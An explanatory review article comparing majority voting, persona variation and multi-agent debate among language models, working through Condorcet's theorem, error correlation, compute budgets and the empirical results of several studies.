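# Does pooling differently framed AI agents beat a single model? The evidence on personas, debate and voting

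## What is being compared, and why pooling answers can help

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and chance plays a part in the choice of each token, so a model asked the same question five times may give three different answers. A user can make the answers vary more by changing the instructions, so that one copy answers as a doctor, another as a statistician and another as a sceptic looking for mistakes, and can then merge the answers into one. Merging fallible judgements is an old idea in statistics and in the theory of juries, and since 2022 it has also been a common way to use extra computation to make a language model more accurate. Whether varying the instructions contributes anything is a separate question, but people writing about "multi-agent" systems often don't distinguish its effect from that of merging answers.

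Asking whether pooling beats a single model can mean two comparisons. The pooled answer of several differently instructed copies can be compared with one copy's answer, or with the pooled answer of the same number of identically instructed copies. Suppose, with invented figures, that one copy gets 70% of questions right, a vote of five identically instructed copies gets 78%, and a vote of five differently instructed copies gets 79%. The varied team beats the single copy by nine points, but eight of those come from having five answers instead of one. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the framing, because it holds the number of answers fixed. The first is still useful for deciding whether to pay for five calls, but not for deciding what to write in the prompts.

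### Agents, personas and ways of pooling

An *agent* is one run, or one continuing conversation, of a language model with its own prompt. Even two agents with the same prompt can give different answers, because each token is chosen at random. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the *temperature*. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the draw becomes a fixed choice of the highest-scoring token, called greedy decoding, and repeated runs come out nearly the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range for getting varied answers.

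One way to make agents differ is to give each a *persona*, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person ("you are an LSAT instructor with a perfect score") or by a certain strategy ("work backwards from the goal"). In *multi-expert prompting*, one model invents several experts, answers as each and merges the answers. A *mixed-model team* runs its agents on different underlying models.

*Pooling* means combining several outputs into one, by any method. A *majority vote* takes the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes (strictly a plurality, though papers rarely make the distinction). Numerical estimates can be averaged, and the squared error of the average is never greater than the average squared error of the individual estimates. A threshold rule suits yes-or-no checks, such as rejecting a proof if at least two of five checkers object, and lets the user weigh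 false alarms differently from misses. Another model call can summarise the outputs. In *multi-agent debate*, the agents read one another's answers and may revise their own before a final vote or judgement.

### Self-consistency, the plain baseline

The simplest way to pool answers uses no personas or discussion. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 of these chains of reasoning per question, all with the same prompt, and kept the most common final answer. They guessed that different correct chains would reach the same answer, while mistaken ones would reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% with a single chain, generated by always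 picking the most likely next token, and 74.4% with the vote. Gains on common-sense questions were smaller, at 1.7 points on one set and 6.3 on another.

They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain. With probabilities adjusted for length, this scored 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong chains. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) supports this finding. It tested seven confidence-weighted rules on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for multiple tests, no rule beat the plain vote in any of the 280 combinations.

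The gain from pooling has shrunk, at least on the tests that made the method famous, where frontier models of 2025 already answer most questions correctly on the first try. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), pooling raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but used about fifteen times as many tokens. The test was small, and the final answer was picked by a second model rather than by counting votes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), a vote of five on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test raised GPT-5 from 97.3% to 99.0%, Claude Opus 4 from 97.1% to 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.6% to 98.6%. Even those gains look uncertain, because a separate single-answer run in the same paper scored 98.8%, 97.9% and 98.6%, which leaves the vote ahead by at most 0.2 points. Two small models that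 started near 60% gained more from the vote, 3.9 and 4.9 points.

Raw gains are a poor way to compare models with very different starting scores. Althoubi compared one sample with a vote of eight on MATH-500, using several open models, including Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode a user can switch on or off without changing the weights. Voting raised the scores of models that reason at length before answering by 1.1 points and those of the others by 3.5, but the reasoning models had far fewer errors left to remove. Both groups achieved a quarter of the gain possible, calculated as (vote − single) / (1 − single).

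Voting can still raise accuracy substantially when a single run leaves room for improvement. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, report that voting over many samples from a gpt-oss model, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, raised its accuracy from 33.8% to 50.0% on olympiad-style science problems. Its accuracy also rose from 58.9% to 76.0% on the February 2026 Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament, and from 78.9% to 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American invitational mathematics exam. These gains required no personas, so a ten-point gain from a persona scheme over one run on such problems may be no more than resampling would have produced.

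### Condorcet's theorem, and voting below 50%

The classical argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, names it as the basis for voting over a model's attempts. The theorem assumes an odd number of voters choosing between two options, where each voter has the same chance p of being right and makes errors independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches zero.

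If five voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and all five with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. Adding these gives the majority an 83.7% chance of being right.

| Each voter right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
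|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| 65% | 71.8% | 76.5% | 88.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

A drop in individual accuracy from 70% to 65% lowers the accuracy of a five-member panel's vote by more than seven points. A persona can make each voter slightly less accurate, and at these sizes the vote loses more accuracy than the individual voters do.

The bottom row holds only when there are two options. With many possible answers, a vote can succeed even if each voter is usually wrong, because the right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer, not a majority. For example, if a model gives the right number on 30% of its attempts and each of fourteen wrong numbers on 5%, then in 40 attempts the right number will appear about twelve times and each wrong one about twice.

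*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) studies the limit of infinitely many samples, in which the vote returns the model's most frequent answer. In its example, a model answers one question with 42 70% of the time and 105 30% of the time. It answers another with 111 40% of the time and with three other numbers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. If 42 and 111 are correct, a large enough vote gets both questions right, but the second needs far more samples. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how reliable the vote is. With K samples, A possible answers and a lead of g over the runner-up, the vote returns the most frequent answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)·exp(−Kg²/2). For the first question the lead is 0.40, and 40 samples guarantee a probability of about 96%. For the second the lead is 0.15, and the same guarantee takes nearly 400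 samples. The bound is cautious, so real votes need fewer samples, but the number needed rises steeply as the lead shrinks.

Althoubi measured how much wrong answers scatter by taking pairs of wrong answers to the same problem and counting how often they matched. On AIME problems, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched 14% of the time with reasoning off and 26% with it on. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, they matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on, partly because each question has four options and so only three possible wrong answers. Reasoning made errors more alike in all ten comparisons. That should hurt voting, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

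When a model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong, adding more votes makes the pooled answer more likely to be wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond from two small models. Voting raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Yet on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively, the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample. As votes are added, the chance of a right answer on each question moves towards 0% or 100%. If the right answer turns up in 30% of samples and a particular wrong one in 45%, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right and a large vote has almost none. If the right answer is the most frequent at 40%, a large vote is right nearly 100% of the time. Overall accuracy can therefore rise even when voting hurts on most questions,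 because large gains on a few can outweigh moderate losses on many.

More variety among the answers therefore does not always improve a vote. It tends to raise the *oracle score*, which is the share of questions on which at least one agent is right and the ceiling for any rule that picks among the answers. But *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that variety can also stop the right answer from being the most common one, which makes the vote less accurate. A team of personas can thus have a higher oracle score and still vote for the right answer less often.

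### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, but the errors of copies of one model are not independent. *Error correlation*, r, measures how strongly two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions. At r = 0.3 both are right on 55.3%, and at r = 1 both are right on 70%, because they are always right or wrong on the same questions.

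Correlation makes the share of right votes swing more from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share for N voters as p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r). Independent voters would have p(1 − p)/N. Equating the two yields an effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With N = 8 and r = 0.3, the example Nitarach uses, this is 8/3.1, or about 2.6. The result never exceeds 1/r, however large N becomes, so at r = 0.3 no crowd counts for more than about 3.3 independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that at r = 0.1 a thousand voters concentrate about as well as ten independent ones.

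This number does not give the majority's accuracy, although authors often read it as if one could look up 2.6 voters in Condorcet's table. The formula concerns only the variance of the vote share. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, explains that with three voters, pairwise correlations do not determine the chance that all three are right. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time and every pair is correlated at 0.3. Different patterns of answers can fit these figures, and all of them have the same effective number of votes. In one pattern, all three voters are right on 55.3% of questions, exactly one is right on 44.1% and none on the rest, so the majority is right 55.3% of the time. In another, all three are right on 40.6%, exactly two on 44.1% and none on 15.3%, so the majority is right 84.7% of the time, which is better than three independent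 voters would do.

Whether adding voters helps depends on where their shared errors fall. *Odds Law* separates two cases for questions with two options. If the shared cause makes some questions harder but leaves each voter's chance of being right above one half on all of them, correlation only increases the number of votes needed to reach the right answer. If it pushes that chance below one half on some questions, enlarging the committee won't correct the answers to those questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds a similar floor on the error rate, using a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks.

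Runs of one model can be very highly correlated. In *Unanimously Bullish*, three calls correlated at 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, roughly the same as a single call, whereas independent calls would have reached 64.9%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked at rough numerical estimates, where being within a factor of ten counts as decent. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two draws from the same model and at 0.591 between draws from different models. At 0.906, 30 draws from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent draws. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to emulate individual voters, and five runs of Claude cast the same vote for more than 99% of them, so pooling the runs could change very little. On olympiad problems, by contrast, wrong answers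 are scattered and voting produces large gains. A correlation measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the correlation on another.

On any one question, separate runs of the same prompt are independent draws. In the estimation study, the correlation between teammates' errors fell to about zero when each error was measured relative to the average error on its own question. The correlation of 0.906 arises across questions, because the model has a typical answer to each and some of those answers are badly off. More runs of the same prompt only estimate the typical answer more precisely. A different prompt can change the typical answer. This is the best theoretical argument for personas, because they might correct errors that no amount of resampling would, though they might equally introduce errors on questions the plain prompt had right.

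### The trade between accuracy and correlation

A persona scheme that ends in a vote helps only if it reduces shared errors by more than it reduces each agent's accuracy. The two effects usually occur together, because an instruction unusual enough to change the answers is often worse than the one it replaces.

A standard model, which *Unanimously Bullish* also uses, gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff between individual accuracy and correlation. It assumes that each question has its own success rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, p and r together determine the majority's accuracy. Three voters with p = 70% and r = 0.3 give a majority that is right 73.2% of the time. If three personas cut r to 0.1, the majority's accuracy rises to 73.8% when each persona is right 68% of the time, but falls to 72.5%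 when each is right 67% of the time. Removing two thirds of the correlation therefore offsets a loss of about two and a half points of accuracy per agent. The break-even loss is somewhat larger for larger panels and would change with other patterns of shared error, but accuracy on a hard test can easily differ by a few points from one prompt to another.

A persona does not always lower accuracy. Ku gave eight models the role of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score, along with a prescribed method of eliminating wrong options. None of the models' accuracy on the 1,037 questions differed significantly from its accuracy with a bare prompt. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.6% with the persona and 98.8% without it. These results leave open whether the persona changed which questions the models got wrong, which also matters for pooling. An instruction that does not change a model's error rate may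 also leave it making the same errors.

A high diversity score does not show that a scheme gains more from diversity than it loses in individual accuracy. One common measure counts how often at least one of two agents is wrong, so it tends to rise when either agent gets worse, and weak agents can score as highly diverse. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found that across trios of different models this measure correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate. It is more useful to compare the pool's accuracy with that of an equally large pool of plain runs.

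### What counts as an equal budget

"Equally large" can mean several things. A *matched budget* gives both methods the same amount of computation, which researchers measure in answers, generated tokens, all tokens read and written, or time. Counting answers is the simplest and works well for comparing a plain vote with a persona vote when their prompts and answers have similar lengths. It works badly when agents discuss, because it ignores the tokens they read. For example, suppose a question has 200 tokens and each answer has 500. Ten plain runs produce ten answers, and so do five agents who answer, read all five answers and then answer again, but the agents read many more tokens.

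| | Ten plain runs | Five agents, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 10 |
| Tokens written | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 14,500 |
| Tokens in all | 7,000 | 19,500 |
| Steps that must wait for one another | 1 | 2 |

The two are equal if we count answers or tokens written. If we count all tokens, both read and written, the discussion uses nearly as many as 28 plain runs, so a fair comparison would be with a vote of about 28. The difference in monetary cost usually falls between these two measures, because providers tend to charge less for a token read than for one written. Long persona descriptions also add tokens to read, though fewer than the discussion does.

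Counting answers can also overstate how much computation a method uses. Iwase and colleagues' technique cuts each chain of reasoning off three quarters of the way through and has the model finish it again, to see whether it reaches the same answer. The second answer takes roughly a quarter of the tokens of a full one, so they compare methods at equal numbers of generated tokens. By that measure, their weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the level where plain voting stops improving.

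Giving every method the same token limit is a weaker control than making them use the same number of tokens. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed up to 960 generated tokens per question for each of three methods: one greedy answer, a vote of three, and a debate between two agents. They did not count prompt tokens. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the vote typically used between 26 and 117 tokens and the debate between 422 and 518. Debate won in only one of the four pairings of model and dataset, beating the vote by 3.4 points on MuSiQue. The experiment does not show whether a vote using as many tokens as the debate would have closed that gap. The vote won two of the other pairings, and the greedy answer won the third, on school arithmetic, with 90.7% against 74.7% for the vote. Hu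 and colleagues suspect a badly chosen temperature. Each voter also had only a third of the greedy run's token limit, which may have lowered the vote's score.

When time is limited, a larger vote can score lower than a smaller one. In a mathematics competition that allowed five hours on one graphics processor for 50 problems, Nitarach ran the smaller gpt-oss model with eight attempts per problem and scored 31 on average over three runs. With 32 attempts the score was 26. By Condorcet's arithmetic, the larger vote should have scored higher, but each attempt had less time, and the share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 32-attempt score comes from one run and the eight-attempt scores ranged from 28 to 35. With enough processors to run all 32 attempts in parallel at full length, the larger vote could well score higher.

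## Debate between copies of one model, tested against a simple vote

Sampling a model repeatedly with the same prompt and taking a vote cannot correct the model's most common answer when that answer is wrong. Debate might, because an agent that reads different reasoning could abandon the wrong answer, though it could also abandon a right one. When the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, debate differs from a vote only in that the agents read each other's reasoning and use more computation.

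### The first debate experiments

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the protocol that later tests usually start from. Three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answer a question separately. The software then pastes the other two copies' full answers into each copy's conversation and asks it to update its own answer, using the others as advice. This step can be repeated. Most debates converge on a single answer.

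In one of their examples, the agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent got the equations wrong and guessed 225. The second found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first agent corrected its ruby count but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560, while the second kept its answer. After one more exchange, both agents answered 595.

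Du and colleagues expected debate to expose mistakes, much as solving an exam problem by a second method does when the two answers disagree. They also expected copies of a model to give conflicting versions of any fact the model was unsure of, and to drop such facts once the conflict appeared. In some of their debates, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which is impossible with a vote over the first answers.

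| | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| One agent revising its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Vote of three | 69.0% | 81.0% | not reported |
| Debate of three | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

Each score is based on 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K is four questions, about one standard error. The vote pooled three answers, whereas a two-round debate generates at least six and requires the agents to read a lot of each other's text. Du and colleagues left the vote out of their factual tasks because the responses were hard to compare. That is true of the short biographies they tested, but not of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge whose answers are letters. The main evidence that discussion adds something to pooling is therefore the arithmetic task, where debate led by nearly thirteen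 points. Du and colleagues also reported that agents could agree on a wrong answer and then confidently affirm it.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave the agents opposing roles. One debater answers, a second is told to disagree, and a third agent acts as judge and ends the debate once it finds a solution it rates as correct. If three rounds pass without one, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. They chose this design because, they argued, a model that has settled on an answer seldom finds a new one by reflecting on its own, a problem they called "degeneration of thought".

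Liang and colleagues tested debate on 200 puzzles whose obvious answer is usually wrong. One asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another with three times its radius. The obvious answer is three, but the right one is four. GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% when it answered directly, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate. The vote may have been a weak baseline, because the paper gives a temperature of zero for all its datasets. If that setting also applied to the vote, the sampled answers would have been nearly identical. The puzzles also favor debate, since an agent told to contradict the first answer has an advantage when first answers are mostly wrong. Adding debaters did not help on a translation task, where human ratings fell from 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters to 3.49 with four.

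Other researchers use debate to help a weaker judge, a person or a model, assess answers that the judge could not produce or check alone. Qian (2026) points out in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that this is a separate purpose, and that its success depends on the judge's verdicts rather than on whether the debaters' joint answer beats a vote.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

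Researchers soon questioned the early results. Huang and colleagues (2024) compared debate with self-consistency on GSM8K, using the same number of answers for each, and debate did no better. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, found that debate did not consistently beat single-agent methods.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's gain comes from pooling and how much from discussion. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five of Llama3.1-8B, all at a temperature of 1. Both are small downloadable models. The plain vote counted the agents' first answers. The debates continued from those answers for two, three or five rounds and ended with another vote, so they used more computation.

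Choi and colleagues tried three debate layouts. In the decentralised layout, every agent reads every other agent's last answer. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers. In the centralised layout, a central agent reads all the answers and writes the updated response. For each model, the table shows the debate with the best average of the nine they ran, which was decentralised for Qwen and sparse for Llama, both with two rounds.

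| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen alone | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama alone | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 81.3% | 87.3% |
| MMLU professional medicine (272) | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| MMLU formal logic (126) | 49.0% | 55.6% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
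| HellaSwag, likeliest next sentence (300) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF, better of two replies (300) | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote has the higher average for both models, but the Qwen result depends heavily on arithmetic. Without that benchmark, Qwen's debate averages 73.4% and its vote 73.2%. Debate beats the vote on four of Qwen's other six benchmarks and ties on a fifth. Its largest lead is eight questions, on CommonsenseQA, but it leads by only three on medicine and two on formal logic. For Llama, this debate layout beats the vote only on HH-RLHF, where guessing would score 50%, and the vote still has a 2.3-point higher average without arithmetic. Another layout put Llama's debate one question ahead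 on formal logic.

Some debates also had lower average scores than one agent answering alone, including six of Qwen's nine debates and all three of Llama's centralised ones. Going from two rounds to five lowered the average score for both models in the decentralised and sparse layouts.

Choi and colleagues may also have found why their results differ from the early ones. A program has to extract the final answer from each response, and it sometimes fails on a response that is correct. They asked agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, which made such failures much rarer. With that format, the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7% for Qwen on GSM8K. When they scored Qwen again with the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. So some of the gain that earlier work credited to discussion could have come from agents writing their answers in a form that was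 easier to extract the second time.

With larger models, debate and voting score about the same. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks, the vote led on two, debate led on one, and they tied on the fourth. All gaps were under two points. With different personas for the small Qwen's agents, the vote still led on GSM8K, but debate moved ahead by about two points on medicine.

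### Why discussion can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about an idealised agent. The agent holds a *belief count* for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. It adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer from another agent.

An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is 60% confident in the right answer. If it reads the answer of one peer with the same counts, there is a 60% chance that the peer is right, which changes the agent's counts to 4 and 2 and raises its confidence to 66.7%. There is a 40% chance that the peer is wrong, which changes the counts to 3 and 3 and lowers confidence to 50%. The agent's expected confidence is therefore still 60% (0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50%).

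The same holds for any number of answers. If an agent has a count of a for the right answer out of a total of s, its confidence in that answer is p = a/s. After it reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected confidence is (a + np)/(s + n), which equals p because a = ps. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*. In this model, debate can raise or lower an individual agent's confidence in the right answer, but on average it neither helps nor harms.

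The theorem applies only when an agent's confidence equals the average confidence of the agents it reads, including itself. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another. If the single peer in the example were right 80% of the time, expected confidence would rise to 63.3%, which is the argument for bringing in a stronger model.

Debate can lower the accuracy of the majority vote even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because reading the same answers correlates their errors and reduces the independence that makes voting work. Five agents with counts of 3 and 2 are each right 60% of the time, and if they vote at once, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they instead read all five answers and answer again before voting, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time.

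The proof assumes that agents count their peers' answers as votes and ignore the arguments behind them. In the proof's model, an agent updates as much after reading a flawless derivation of 595 as after reading a muddled derivation of 225. People who favour debate expect better arguments to win more often. If they do, confidence in the right answer rises on average and the theorem no longer applies.

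The measured accuracies support the theorem only in part. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of the five Qwen agents stayed within about a point on four of the seven benchmarks, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, it was 81.4% when agents answered alone and 54.0% in round one, then changed much less, which suggests that the first exchange caused most of the drop. Debate thus appears to have made Qwen's agents worse at arithmetic, the benchmark that contributes most to the vote's lead. The theorem doesn't account for this, because a neutral process would not cause such a drop.

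### When debate should beat a vote, in theory

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can beat a vote under other assumptions. In their model, a hidden concept, such as the correct reading of a problem, governs what agents write. Agents treat each response as evidence about that concept and update by Bayes' rule. If at least one agent's initial response fits the true concept better than any rival concept, reading it raises the other agents' expected accuracy. Under some further conditions, the debate's final answer is right more often than the initial vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) restate this result in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

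Suppose an agent gives the true concept a probability of 30% and reads a response that is ten times as likely under the true concept as under its rival. Its confidence in the true concept rises to 3/(3 + 0.7), or 81%. Counting votes could not move it that far on the basis of one answer. But if the response instead favours the rival by the same factor, confidence in the true concept falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 7), or 4%. Hu, Tan and colleagues' result therefore depends on right answers being more convincing than wrong ones, at least to the agents that read them.

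Yoa and colleagues see the two theories as compatible. Debate neither helps nor hurts when identical agents trade answers evenly, and it corrects errors when one agent has something that the others can recognise as right. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do recognise it.

### How often agents change their minds, and in which direction

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) counted changes in the agents' answers. They ran ten copies of each of three small models for three rounds on school word problems with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and on difficult science, logic and accounting questions from MMLU (MMLU-Hard). In the debates, each agent saw its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the main control, called *isolated self-correction*, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous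 answer. Both methods ended with a vote among the ten agents.

| Model and test | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Team score, debate | Team score, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
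| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly because agents had to read so much text. Every row except the first is based on 100 questions.

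The first two columns can't be compared directly, because only agents with a right answer can abandon it and only the rest can correct themselves. If a share a of the agents is right, a fraction v of those switch to a wrong answer and a fraction c of the rest correct themselves, the new share is a(1 − v) + (1 − a)c. The share rises only when a is below c/(c + v). On MMLU-Hard this break-even share is 59% for Qwen, 54% for Ministral and 42% for Llama. A single pass by one agent scores 57.3%, 53.7% and 46.0%, so the changes in each direction nearly cancel. The martingale theorem predicts roughly this result, even though these agents read one another's reasons as well as their answers.

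Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard seems to have a different cause. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a second control in which agents received reasoning about unrelated questions. Ministral scored 31.3% with this irrelevant text, also far below its 48.3% with no added text, so much of the harm seems to come from having a long, distracting prompt. On the same test, Qwen scored 63.2% with irrelevant reasoning, significantly better than its 58.8% with real debate. The unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic patterns, but peers' reasoning about the actual question should still have helped more.

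Agents conform even when they see few of their peers. After seeing only two peers, Qwen's agents gave the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time on GSM-Hard, against 73.4% after seeing all nine. Following the majority is often sensible because the majority is often right, but it adds nothing to a vote and removes dissent that a later vote could have used. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones under peer pressure, even in teams where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. When agents debated the quality of other texts in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), the first round significantly amplified every judging bias tested, with little sign of recovery in later rounds.

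Some results favour debate, but the studies often don't compare it with a vote. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a two-agent debate with a separate judge model beat self-reflection in 20 of 21 settings. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), by contrast, tested debates of three to seven agents and found little or no gain over one agent. On contract-review questions, one agent scored 83.4% and no debate reached 81%.

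More recent models may change their answers much less. Qian staged debates on 50 questions of political and social opinion among committees that included GPT-5.6 models. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement with their peers in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 10% to 19% for agents told to be hostile. The tone affected their choices far less, and 92% to 97% of final choices were the same as the initial ones. These questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the agents were right to keep their answers. If recent models are as steady on factual questions, debate would do them less damage than it does to small models, but it would also correct fewer mistakes.

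### Remedies that use confidence and different starting answers

If even-handed exchange is neutral, debate needs something that favours right answers, and confidence is one candidate. The agent in the earlier example had counts of 3 and 2. If its peers are more confident when they are right, so that a right answer adds two to its count and a wrong one adds one, the agent's expected confidence in the right answer rises from 60% to 62.9%. But meaningful confidence figures are hard to get. Du and colleagues' agents claimed high confidence in nearly everything when asked, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in every configuration.

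Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use reinforcement learning to train the model for debate. Agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and are rewarded for high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. A second reward, for reaching the correct answer after reading the others, trains them to use their peers' confidence. The researchers also sample more answers than they need and start the debate with the subset that contains the most distinct ones, so that the right answer is more likely to be among them. They report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six question-answering benchmarks.

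The vote as defined is at a disadvantage because it counts only one answer per agent, while the diverse start draws on a larger pool. The training also rewards correct answers, so a fair control would be a vote among equally trained agents over the whole pool.

Choosing varied starting answers also discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose ten samples contain 42 six times, 40 twice, and 36 and 48 once each, and that 42 is correct. A vote over all ten picks 42. A starting group of five chosen for variety includes all four answers and one repeat, so 42 has at most two of the five places. The debaters then have to reach by argument the answer a vote would have given. The method should work best where the right answer is rare but easy to recognise, and can do harm where it is common. Zhu and colleagues' proof that the method helps assumes that having more distinct starting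 answers never makes success less likely.

Yoa and colleagues measure confidence by the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, instead of relying on stated confidence. A leading agent first answers alone, and the process stops there if every token of its final answer was sufficiently probable. Otherwise the leader gets input from one other agent at a time, first a critic, then a supporter and, if necessary, an expert, and revises its answer after each. On a set of competition problems, the most confident answers by this measure were right 85.5% of the time and the least confident 50.9%.

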